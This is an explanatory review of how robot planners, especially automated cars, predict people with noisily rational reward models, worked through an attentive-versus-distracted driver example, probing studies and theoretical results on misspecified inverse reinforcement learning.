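# Hand-specified reward models of people in robot planning, and what happens when they are wrong

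## How a robot plans with a reward model of a person

A robot that moves among people has to predict what they will do, as when an automated car changes lanes beside another driver. Many robots make these predictions with a reward model, a function that scores each action a person could take and is assumed to describe what the person is trying to achieve. The robot predicts that the person will probably choose an action with a high score.

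Designers write these reward functions by hand or estimate them from recorded behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Because people differ, a robot often has several functions, one for each type of person, and infers from someone's behaviour which one fits. If no setting of the model's parameters matches the real person, the model is misspecified, and the robot can mispredict the person's behaviour and draw wrong conclusions about them.

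### Why people are not moving obstacles

The traditional planner for an automated car forecasts the path of every nearby vehicle and then looks for a route that avoids them all. It treats human drivers as moving obstacles, but drivers react to the car. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, points out that people brake when a car starts to merge in front of them, and that a planner that doesn't account for this reaction becomes far too cautious. Its car never gets to merge onto a busy highway, or it sits at a four-way stop while everyone else goes. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot problem". Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, trace it to planners that treat the forecast paths of other drivers as fixed while the drivers' intentions are still unclear.

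With a reward model, the robot no longer treats the person's path as fixed. The person's score depends on the robot's action as well as their own, so a different plan for the robot yields a different forecast for the person. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) used this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, with a single driver reward function that they had learned from driving data. Their car merged ahead of a driver to make the driver slow down, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to make the driver go first. The planner found these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, by searching for the plan with the best predicted result. In a simulator test with ten drivers, described in detail in Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the drivers slowed down significantly when the car planned for it, though their speeds did not exactly match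 the model's forecast.

### The parts of the model

For example, a robot car might need to move into the neighbouring lane, where a person is driving slightly behind it. When the robot moves towards that lane, the person can brake or keep the same speed.

The physical state is everything about the scene that the robot can measure. In Sadigh's simulator, it consists of each car's two position coordinates, heading and speed. Each car has two controls, steering and acceleration, and an equation of motion computes the next state from the present state and both cars' controls. The robot chooses its own controls but does not know the driver's, so it uses the rest of the model to predict them.

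What the driver does also depends on the person's type, a hidden trait that no sensor measures directly, such as whether the driver is paying attention. A type can also be a goal, such as the item a shopper is walking towards in the grocery-store example from *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026). The robot's hypothesis space is the full set of types or reward functions it can consider. In the driving example, the only types are attentive and distracted, so the robot cannot represent a driver who accelerates to close the gap.

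Each type has its own reward function, usually a weighted sum of features such as closeness to another car or distance from the lane centre. Each feature's weight is a number for how much the person cares about it. The example uses two features, braking and collision risk. Braking lowers either driver's reward by 2 and avoids any risk of a collision. Keeping speed has no penalty of its own but carries a collision risk of 1. The attentive driver gives collision risk a weight of 4 and the distracted driver gives it a weight of 1. Keeping speed therefore scores −4 for the attentive driver and −1 for the distracted one, while braking scores −2 for both.

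A person who always took the best-scoring action would be perfectly predictable, and nobody is. The usual remedy is to model people as noisily rational: they choose better-scoring actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The literature also calls this Boltzmann-rational choice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces it to work by Luce in 1959 and Ziebart in 2010. The number β, the rationality coefficient, expresses how reliably the person picks the best action. It runs from 0, which means acting at random, towards infinity, which means never missing the best action. With β = 1 the attentive driver brakes with probability

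e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.881,

and the distracted driver with probability

e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹) = 0.269.

| Type | Reward for braking | Reward for keeping speed | Probability of braking (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | −2 | −4 | 0.881 |
| Distracted | −2 | −1 | 0.269 |

The choice of β matters as much as the choice of weights. At β = 0 both drivers brake half the time, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which type they are. At β = 2 the attentive driver brakes with probability 0.982 and the distracted one with probability 0.119. Since β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every score, and we cannot tell the two apart from data on choices alone. Lu and colleagues mention that β can also be read as how confident the robot should be in its model of the person.

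The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the types. Suppose it starts at one half each. After each observed action, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that such a person would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" rises to 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269) = 0.766. If the driver keeps speed, it falls to 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.731) = 0.140. A second nudge that also ends in braking would raise it from 0.766 to 0.915. Each update depends only on the ratio between the two predicted probabilities, which is about 3.3 to 1 for braking. The accuracy of the belief therefore depends on the numbers the designer put into the reward functions.

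The robot has a reward function too, for instance one that favours progress and penalises collisions. For each candidate plan, it predicts how each type of driver would respond, scores the outcomes by its own reward function and weights the scores by its belief. It looks ahead only a limited number of steps, called its planning horizon. It then carries out the first step of the best plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. In the example, a robot with an even belief expects the driver to brake for a merge with probability 0.575. This rises to 0.738 after a nudge that made the driver brake and falls to 0.355 after a nudge that the driver ignored, in which case waiting may well be the better plan. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) shows a car that merges ahead of an attentive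 driver and drops the manoeuvre when the driver seems distracted.

These last figures assume that the driver sees a nudge and a merge as equally dangerous. The robot used the driver's response to a nudge to forecast the response to a merge. The example's model gives keeping speed a collision risk of 1 in both cases, so the probabilities 0.881 and 0.269 apply to both a distant nudge and a real merge. The calculation doesn't test whether real drivers see the two as equally dangerous.

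The driver is also trying to predict the robot, so strictly speaking the two are playing a game in which each plan depends on the other. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling it that way: the computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria and the robot could not tell which one the driver had in mind, and people do not solve games in everyday tasks. The work on driving simplifies the game to a leader–follower version. The robot commits to a plan, and the driver picks the best response to it. The designer assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan. Sadigh defends this assumption by arguing that a driver can extrapolate another car's movement over a short horizon, but concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations.

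### Predicting a person and serving a person

Robots use reward functions of people either to predict what a person will do or to decide what the robot itself should do. With a driver in the next lane, the robot has its own goal and needs the driver's reward function only for prediction. When the robot works for the person, such as a passenger or the user of an assistive arm, the person's reward function defines the robot's goal. Dragan gives the example of a car that faces both cases, because it shares its objective with its passenger but not with other drivers, who have their own destinations.

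The mathematics of inference is much the same in both cases. A robot can treat a user's corrections, comparisons and orders to stop as noisily rational choices and use them to update its belief about what the user wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, uses the same formula to estimate a reward function from people's choices between a model's answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann-rational choice as the standard model of human decision-making in RLHF.

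The effect of an error depends on whose reward function is wrong. If the car has the wrong reward function for another driver, it pursues the right goal but mispredicts that driver, and the danger comes when the driver does something it didn't expect. An error in the passenger's reward function makes the car pursue the wrong goal, even if it predicts traffic perfectly.

### Probing a driver: the 2016 study

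In the driving example, the robot learns nothing about the person's type by staying in its lane. Without a nudge there is no collision risk, so the weights 4 and 1 both multiply zero, and keeping speed scores 0 for both types. Both types then brake with the same probability, 0.119, and Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief unchanged. The types differ only in how they respond to collision risk, so the robot has to create a small risk by nudging to tell them apart.

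Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, built a planner that deliberately acts to learn about a driver. In principle, a robot facing a driver of unknown type has to solve a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. An exact solution would strike the best balance between learning about the driver and getting on with the journey, but computing one is infeasible for continuous movements. Earlier robots had mostly just watched, updating a belief from whatever the person happened to do and planning on the current estimate. Sadigh and colleagues instead gave the robot a reward for learning.

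They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, −Σ b log b, which is greatest when all types are equally probable and zero when one type is certain. The reward for learning is the expected drop in entropy. An even belief over two types has an entropy of 1 bit. In the driving example, a nudge reduces this to 0.70 bits on average, a gain of 0.30 bits, while staying in lane gains nothing. The planner multiplies the gain by a constant λ, which the researchers chose by experiment, and adds the result to the car's ordinary driving reward. They explain that the ordinary reward is needed, at the very least for safety, so that the car keeps avoiding collisions while it tests someone.

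The search is harder than in the example because steering and acceleration vary continuously. For every candidate plan, the planner has to find the driver's best response over the whole horizon, which is an optimisation inside an optimisation. The method avoids solving the inner problem afresh for each small change in the robot's plan. The slope of the driver's reward is zero at the driver's best response, and it must also be zero at the new best response after the robot's plan shifts a little. Differentiating that condition gives a formula for how far the response shifts, which lets the planner improve its plan step by step along a gradient. The method ran close to real time.

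The planner models the driver in two slightly different ways. During the search, it assumes the driver picks the best-scoring response. It allows for noise only in the belief update, where lower-scoring actions are exponentially less likely. In the example, the search would predict that attentive drivers always brake and distracted drivers never do.

The researchers used IRL to fit a general driver model to driving recorded in a simulator, among automated cars on fixed routes. According to Sadigh's thesis, the recordings came from a single driver. The features covered limits on the controls, the road edges, the lane centre, speed, and closeness to other cars. The researchers then adjusted the reward weights by hand, giving collision avoidance less weight for the "distracted" driver than for the "attentive" one. The distracted model used no recordings of distracted drivers. The paper describes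 a more direct method, collecting demonstrations from people whose state the researchers have measured, but the experiments did not use it.

The car probed these drivers by nudging into the lane of a driver beside it on a highway, braking in front of a driver following it, and inching forward into an intersection. Sadigh and colleagues expected attentive drivers to respond visibly and distracted drivers to carry on. On the highway, they expected attentive drivers to slow down or, if aggressive, speed up. They compared the probing robot with a passive one that optimised only collision avoidance under its current belief and updated that belief from whatever it saw. Against simulated drivers who followed the reward functions exactly, the probing robot reached a more accurate belief in every situation. The passive robot sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, and vice versa.

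Eight people, two women and six men aged 21 to 26, then drove against the same planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All had a licence and at least two years of driving experience. Each person drove in all four combinations of robot behaviour (probing or passive) and driver state (attentive or distracted). The researchers told them to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive runs, and to play a game on a mobile phone in the distracted runs. The study measured the probability the robot assigned to "attentive" as the drive went on.

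That probability averaged .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones. Both figures pool the probing robot with the passive one, so they show that the method separates the two groups but don't measure how accurate probing is. The evidence for probing is the significant interaction between robot type and driver attention (F = 1444.8). Compared with the passive robot, the probing robot assigned a higher probability of "attentive" to attentive drivers and a lower one to those playing the game. The recorded drives show that this is because the two groups reacted differently to probing. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance from a car that nudged in or braked ahead of them, and they tended to slow down and stay out of the intersection when it inched forward. With the passive robot, the two groups drove much alike.

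The robot's path also changed with its belief about the driver. It returned to its lane when the driver beside it was distracted, braked less hard when the driver behind it was distracted, and stopped or even backed up at the intersection to make room.

The result is real but narrow. The very large F values come from repeated measurements of the same eight young drivers, in a simulator where mistakes had no consequences for them. The study also measured the robot's belief about whether a driver was attentive, not its forecast of what the driver would do. The robot can tell the two groups apart if their reward functions differ in the right direction, and lowering the collision weight by hand is enough for that. But judging whether a merge is safe requires the probability that this driver will brake, and a model can classify drivers correctly while getting that probability badly wrong. Suppose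 distracted drivers in the example actually brake for a nudge 10 per cent of the time, not 26.9 per cent. Braking would still be evidence that a driver is attentive, but the robot would be too optimistic about merging ahead of a distracted one.

### Limits the researchers stated, and what followed

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged the central weakness of their method. It needs a reward function for each type of person, and such a function "might be difficult to acquire, and might not be accurate". They also assumed that a person's type stays fixed during the encounter. But drivers change, and probing may itself change them. For example, a defensive driver may turn aggressive when a car keeps edging into the lane. The researchers had not tested whether people accept being probed, and they listed safe exploration as an open problem.

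The robot's own reward function was also hard to write down. Sadigh's thesis reports that during the experiments, the car's ordinary reward function, which traded safety against reaching a goal, proved insufficient. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the human driver's vehicle or collided with it, and in others it left the road.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer account that joins the two 2016 papers, Sadigh, Landolfi, Sastry and colleagues (2018) found that probing improved the car's efficiency as well as its estimate of the driver. They also extended the method from driving styles to intentions. In one simulation, which the thesis also describes, the car slows and shifts aside to see whether the driver next to it wants to merge. A driver who does want to merge starts to move over, and the car can infer the intention from that movement.

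The framework is still in use ten years later. Lu and colleagues run noisily rational prediction on a graphics processor 125 times a second and have shown a real robot moving safely among several people with different destinations. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) keep the belief and the probing but replace the reward functions with a list of intents, such as yielding or merging aggressively, each with typical motions. The designer still has to do the hard part, which is describing each kind of person beforehand. The parameters come from clustering recorded drives or from expert judgement, and they stay fixed while the car drives.

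Wang and colleagues study when a planner should stop probing. Their planner describes the driver by a single number, such as a degree of aggressiveness, and keeps a running estimate of it with a variance. While the variance is large, the planner favours informative moves and keeps a wider safety margin. As the variance shrinks, the planner probes less and narrows the margin. In 500 simulated lane merges, this planner succeeded in 94.6 per cent of runs and collided in 1.2 per cent, compared with 86.6 and 3.0 per cent for their reimplementation of the 2018 probing method. They also prove a bound on how much performance the car loses by not knowing the driver's true value, assuming that this value stays constant through the encounter and that the variance correctly reflects the error of the estimate. The second assumption can fail even after many observations if the planner's model of how drivers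 respond is wrong, because the variance may shrink while the estimate settles on the wrong value.

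## Getting a reward function for each type of person

The forecasts in the driving example depend on four numbers: a braking weight of 2, collision weights of 4 for the attentive driver and 1 for the distracted driver, and β = 1. To get such numbers, a designer has to choose which types of driver and which features to include, then either set the weights by hand or use IRL to estimate them from recordings.

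### Choosing types, features and weights

Each new type needs its own weights, and the robot needs more observations to tell the types apart, so a separate type is only worth adding if its members respond differently to something the robot might do. Features have to be things the robot can measure or compute from the scene, such as distance and speed. That leaves out many real reasons for driving a certain way, such as being late or having a sleeping child in the back seat.

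A weighted sum of features fixes how much of one feature a person will trade for another. Braking lowers the attentive driver's reward by 2, and each unit of collision risk lowers it by 4, so this driver will brake to avoid any risk above 0.5. The distracted driver prefers braking only when the risk exceeds 2, which is twice the risk of the nudge. Designers can use these exchange rates to check hand-set weights, because it is easier to judge whether a driver would brake for a given risk than whether 4 is the right weight.

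Sadigh and colleagues set their distracted driver's weights by hand. One advantage of this method is that it requires no recordings of dangerous behaviour. But the lowered collision weight is not based on any real distracted driver. A designer could have defended a collision weight of 0.5 or 1.5 as easily as 1, and the predicted probability of braking would have been 0.182 or 0.378 instead of 0.269.

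### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

The prediction model goes from a reward function to the probability of each action. IRL does the reverse, searching for the reward function that makes the recorded actions probable. The most common version is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes it as modelling a person who maximises reward while randomising their actions as much as possible. For a single choice, this gives the noisily rational formula.

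Suppose that researchers nudge drivers whom they know to be attentive 1,000 times, and the drivers brake 881 times. The researchers set β = 1 and, for the moment, a braking weight of 2. They guess a collision weight, say 1, and compute the model's probability for each recorded action. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how well the guess fits. To improve the guess, they compare the total collision risk that the model predicts with the total that the drivers took. With a collision weight of 1, the model predicts that drivers keep their speed 731 times, but they did so only 119 times, so the weight has to go up. The researchers stop adjusting it when the two totals agree. This happens when the collision weight exceeds the braking weight by ln(881/119) = 2.0, which gives a collision weight of 4.

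The nudges alone don't determine both weights. A braking weight of 1 and a collision weight of 3 would fit the nudge data equally well, because the fit depends only on the difference between the weights. The researchers also need recordings from a situation with a different collision risk, such as driving with no nudge. If drivers brake 119 times in 1,000 there, the braking weight must be 2. IRL therefore needs varied situations as well as many observations.

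Each action a driver takes changes what the driver faces next, so the algorithm scores an action by its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the situation it leads to. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher for people who care more about the future. In maximum-entropy IRL, the value of a situation is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its action scores. For the attentive driver facing a nudge, this is ln(e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = −1.87 if we ignore later steps. The algorithm has to recompute all these values for each setting of the weights it tries. The researcher supplies γ and the transition model, which describes how actions change the situation.

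A related model, also often called Boltzmann-rational, scores each action as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step onwards. The two models agree for a single choice but differ over several steps. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single best estimate, but Hong and colleagues note that it scales less well to large problems.

The fitted weights are less certain when the sample is small. With 100 nudges instead of 1,000, the 95 per cent interval for the collision weight runs from about 3.4 to 4.6, and the predicted probability of braking from 0.80 to 0.93. Looking further ahead can increase the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in a recovered reward into two parts, one from estimating how the person behaves and one from estimating the long-run value of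 actions. Its bound multiplies the behaviour error by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.98.

### Why the type has to be measured separately

In the calculation above, the researchers knew that the drivers were attentive. Suppose instead that they record a random mixture, half attentive and half distracted. These drivers brake in 57.5 per cent of nudges, and IRL returns a single collision weight of 2.3, which describes neither group. If the researchers nudge each driver only once, they can't tell from the data that there are two groups. Identical drivers who each brake with probability 0.575 would produce the same braking rate, and so would a population in which 57.5 per cent always brake and the rest never do.

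In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe this as a general problem with brief records of many people. People may act differently at a given moment because they have different plans or because they are at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls, where a 2 per cent rise in a candidate's support after a speech could mean that 2 per cent of voters switched to the candidate, or that 6 per cent switched to the candidate and 4 per cent switched away.

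Following the same driver over several nudges helps separate the types. In the mixed population, 42.4 per cent of drivers brake twice in a row, against 33.1 per cent if all drivers were alike. An algorithm can use this difference to split the drivers into groups, but not to identify what distinguishes them. The drivers who brake more might be attentive, timid or driving cars with better brakes. Researchers can't solve this by labelling drivers as attentive because they braked, since the fitted model would then show attentive drivers braking more whether or not they do.

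To fit a reward function for distracted drivers, researchers need a measure of attention that doesn't depend on how drivers respond to the robot car's nudge, for example from an eye tracker or an assigned task. Sadigh and colleagues had drivers play a phone game in their simulator test, and they could have fitted such a function to the recordings. A designer would still have to assume that it also describes distracted drivers on a highway.

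### Five ways the model can be wrong

Even with good recordings, a designer can misspecify the model. The model can lack a type or a feature, have a wrong weight, use a wrong rule for how people choose, or treat a person's type as fixed when it changes during the encounter.

A missing type is a kind of person that no reward function in the set describes, like the driver who accelerates to close the gap. The example's model doesn't include accelerating, so the designer has to record it as another action, probably keeping speed, which makes the driver look distracted. Steinhardt and Evans point out a related mistake. If the modeller wrongly thinks that a person could have taken some action, IRL may produce a reward function in which the person strongly dislikes it. For example, the driver of a heavily loaded lorry who can't slow down in time would seem not to mind collisions.

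A missing feature can make one type look exactly like another. Suppose attentive drivers also care about being hit from behind, with a weight of 3, and a car is following closely, so braking carries a rear-end risk of 1. Braking scores −2 − 3 = −5 and keeping speed still scores −4, so an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.269. A model without the feature gives distracted drivers the same probability, so more nudges in the same traffic would not reveal the mistake.

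A wrong weight can come from a small sample, a hand-set guess or recordings made under different conditions, such as in a simulator. It is the easiest of the five errors to repair, because some setting of the model's parameters is correct and more data from the right conditions will move the estimate towards it.

The rule for how people choose can be wrong because people's mistakes aren't random. Noisy rationality treats every departure from the best action as noise, but people procrastinate, misjudge probabilities and act on false information. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. One IRL model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she relaxes for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate returns roughly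 to where it started, because under this model the whole sequence can only be very noisy behaviour. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards, and never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

The "distracted" type in the driving example contains an error of this kind. Someone looking at a phone doesn't want a crash any more than before, but hasn't seen the car move over. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which a person walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk. Lowering the collision weight can reproduce how often distracted drivers brake, but it attributes their behaviour to indifference instead of inattention. The model would therefore miss that a distracted driver may look up and brake when the robot sounds its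 horn, because the modelled driver would still care little about the danger.

The last error is to assume that a person's type stays fixed during the encounter. A driver may put the phone down between the nudge and the merge. If one driver in ten switches type in that interval, the robot's belief that a driver who braked is attentive should fall from 0.766 to 0.713 by the time it merges. A designer can build switching into the model, but must then estimate the switching rate too.

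### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the reward

More data would not let researchers separate β from the reward gap (the reward for braking minus the reward for keeping speed), because a driver's choices depend only on the product of the two. Even if researchers knew that a driver brakes for a nudge exactly 88.1 per cent of the time, several combinations of β and the reward gap would fit that figure.

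| Reward gap | β | Probability of braking | Reading of the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | Prefers braking and usually does it |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | Prefers braking half as strongly and chooses more reliably |
| −2 | −1 | 0.881 | Prefers to keep speed and usually picks the worse action |

The first two rows differ only in scale. The third reverses what the driver wants, and a designer can rule it out only by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to do what is good for them by their own standards.

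Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the ambiguity is general. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A helper that knows only the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

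Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, such as that a person wants nothing and has fixed reactions, or that they want exactly whatever they happen to do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length with both the planner and the reward reversed, as in the third row of the table.

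Program length depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer than the absurd ones, since it has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture. They conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation can't supply these.

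How much this matters depends on what the robot does with the reward function. A robot that only predicts the driver's behavior can use any row of the table, because every row gives the same probability of braking. The rows also agree in new situations if the whole reward function changes scale or sign along with β. A robot that tries to help the driver would do opposite things under the first and third rows. The fixed-reactions explanation doesn't help even with prediction, because it implies nothing about situations the researchers haven't recorded.

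### Learning people's biases from known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and look for the smallest assumptions that avoid it. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks and that researchers know what the person wanted in some of them. An algorithm can then learn how the person plans, including their biases, from the tasks with known rewards, and use this to infer the rewards in the others. For example, researchers might give drivers goals on a test track, learn how they plan, and then infer their rewards in ordinary traffic. Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards, which assumes that people are close to rational. In this version, the algorithm starts from a perfectly rational planner and adjusts the planner and rewards together.

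They tested both on simulated people moving through randomly generated mazes of 14 by 14 squares. In each maze, seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The simulated people were of twelve kinds: a perfect planner, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

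Averaged over the twelve types of people, assuming perfect rationality scored 67.0 per cent and assuming noisy rationality scored 79.7. Learning the planner from known rewards scored 89.5 per cent, and learning it by starting from a rational planner scored 86.4. Compared with assuming noisy rationality, learning from known rewards gained most for noisy people who overweighted the near future but foresaw this and planned around it, scoring 98.8 per cent against 74.5. Without the rational starting point, the second learning method scored only 2.6 per cent, as expected from the impossibility result.

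The learned planner was a neural network that only approximates planning, which made it less accurate. For people who planned perfectly, it recovered 86.9 per cent, while an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The results in their appendix can be read less pessimistically. The exact algorithm assumed a fixed kind of person and did best when that assumption was right. It averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve kinds, and fell to 8.7 per cent for noisily rational people.

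The appendix also reports how well each method predicted the simulated person's actions in new mazes. These are the scores for people who planned perfectly.

| Method | Reward obtained (% of maximum) | Actions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1 | 25.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Joint learning from a rational start | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Joint learning without that start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

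The method that predicted actions best had learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted. This is partly because several actions are often equally good, which makes exact prediction hard. Still, a designer who checks a reward model only by its predictions can't conclude that the rewards are right. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly represents the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

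### How far a small error in the choice rule carries

No designer will have a perfect rule for how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct rule gives a nearly correct reward function. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. They measure the error in the rule by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the assumed and real action probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. They measure the error in the reward function by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

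The discouraging theorem covers actions that vary continuously, like pressure on a brake pedal. For any set of recordings and any assumed rule, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the rule in every situation and who would most probably have produced exactly those recordings. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct the person by adding to the assumed rule an enormous preference for the exact actions in the recordings, within intervals so narrow that the overall behaviour hardly changes. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, the recording contains the single choice 1, and the algorithm infers that the person likes high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers, but has an unexplained preference for a tiny region around 1. Hong and colleagues consider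 such people unlikely, because their bias would have to match the particular actions that the researchers happened to record.

The encouraging theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the weights, for both the real person and the assumed rule. Roughly, once raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Under this assumption, and if only one setting of the weights fits best, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 2/c times the KL divergence, where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the weights. The linear bound applies to the squared error, so the distance between the weights can grow with the square root of the divergence.

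The driving example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose attentive drivers have a slight habit of not braking, so they brake 85.0 per cent of the time instead of the 88.1 per cent their weights imply. The KL divergence is about 0.0042. If the designer allows collision weights from 0 to 6, c is 0.0177, and the theorem limits the error in the collision weight to 0.69. IRL would return 3.73 instead of 4, an error of only 0.27. The constant c is small because drivers with a weight near 6 almost always brake, so changing the weight hardly changes their behaviour.

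Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases, a wrong idea of how actions affect the world and a wrong discount rate. The factor for wrong dynamics contains 1/(1 − γ)². With the settings of their maze experiments (five actions, a goal reward of 3 and γ = 0.98), it comes to 75,000. That is far too large to guarantee anything, so the case for optimism rests on the experiments.

Three of these mazes had a goal of unknown reward, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava to avoid. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The simulated people either underestimated that chance or cared too little about the future, but the algorithm assumed they were noisily rational. Hong and colleagues also tested the algorithm on Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where it had to infer the pad's location. The simulated players misjudged the engines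 or hadn't finished learning the game. In both settings, small behaviour errors went with small reward errors, and the reward error rose steadily with the behaviour error.

For real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the rule that players were assumed to follow, in steps, from near-perfect play towards the imitation model, and the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This supports the theorem, but in a very easy case. The algorithm had only one unknown number to find, the true answer was always among its candidates, and the paper thanks members of the researchers' own laboratory for the demonstrations. A designer who fits several weights and may have left out some features has no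 guarantee that the true answer is among the candidates.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, reach more pessimistic conclusions. Their paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which errors are harmless, assuming unlimited data. If an algorithm assumes that people are perfectly rational, no error is harmless. If it assumes noisy rationality, it still finds a reward function with the right best actions as long as the real person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. A driver who should brake meets this condition whether they do so 60 or 99 per cent of the time. To recover the person's full ranking of possible behaviours, the algorithm can be wrong only about β. The same holds for maximum-entropy IRL and its equivalent of β.

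A wrong β is harmless if the robot uses the same value throughout, because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves something similar for rewards that a robot carries over to new environments. A person who is more or less random than the algorithm assumes acts like someone with a rescaled reward. If the person is also slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward transfers as well as the person's own mistaken one, apart from the usual estimation error. A wrong β can still distort predictions when a designer sets the weights by hand and borrows β from another study. With the attentive driver's weights, a borrowed β of 2 changes the predicted probability of braking from 0.881 to 0.982.

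Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if any reward function is possible, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or transition model can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward.

A reward function inferred with one discount factor can produce different behaviour in a planner that uses another. Suppose a reward function gives 9 for entering a lane and −10 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.9 the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the pair has no effect on behaviour and IRL cannot detect it. With γ = 0.95 the total is −0.5. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 keeps the total at 0 for γ = 0.9 but makes it −500 for γ = 0.95. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.9 can't rule out a reward function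 containing the larger pair, and a planner that used this function with γ = 0.95 would strongly avoid the lane.

The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous choice rule, including noisy rationality, guarantees a good reward when the observed behaviour is slightly off. For example, a driver who slightly prefers braking might brake 50.5 per cent of the time, and one who slightly prefers keeping speed might brake 49.5 per cent of the time. These drivers behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate's measure of distance ignores the overall size of rewards, so confusing the two drivers counts as a complete error. The danger is much smaller for a driver with a strong preference, as the shift from 88.1 to 85.0 per cent showed.

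Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between weights. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 puts its weights far from the originals without changing what the person wants, while two reward functions with tiny weights can be very close and represent opposite preferences. They also object that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

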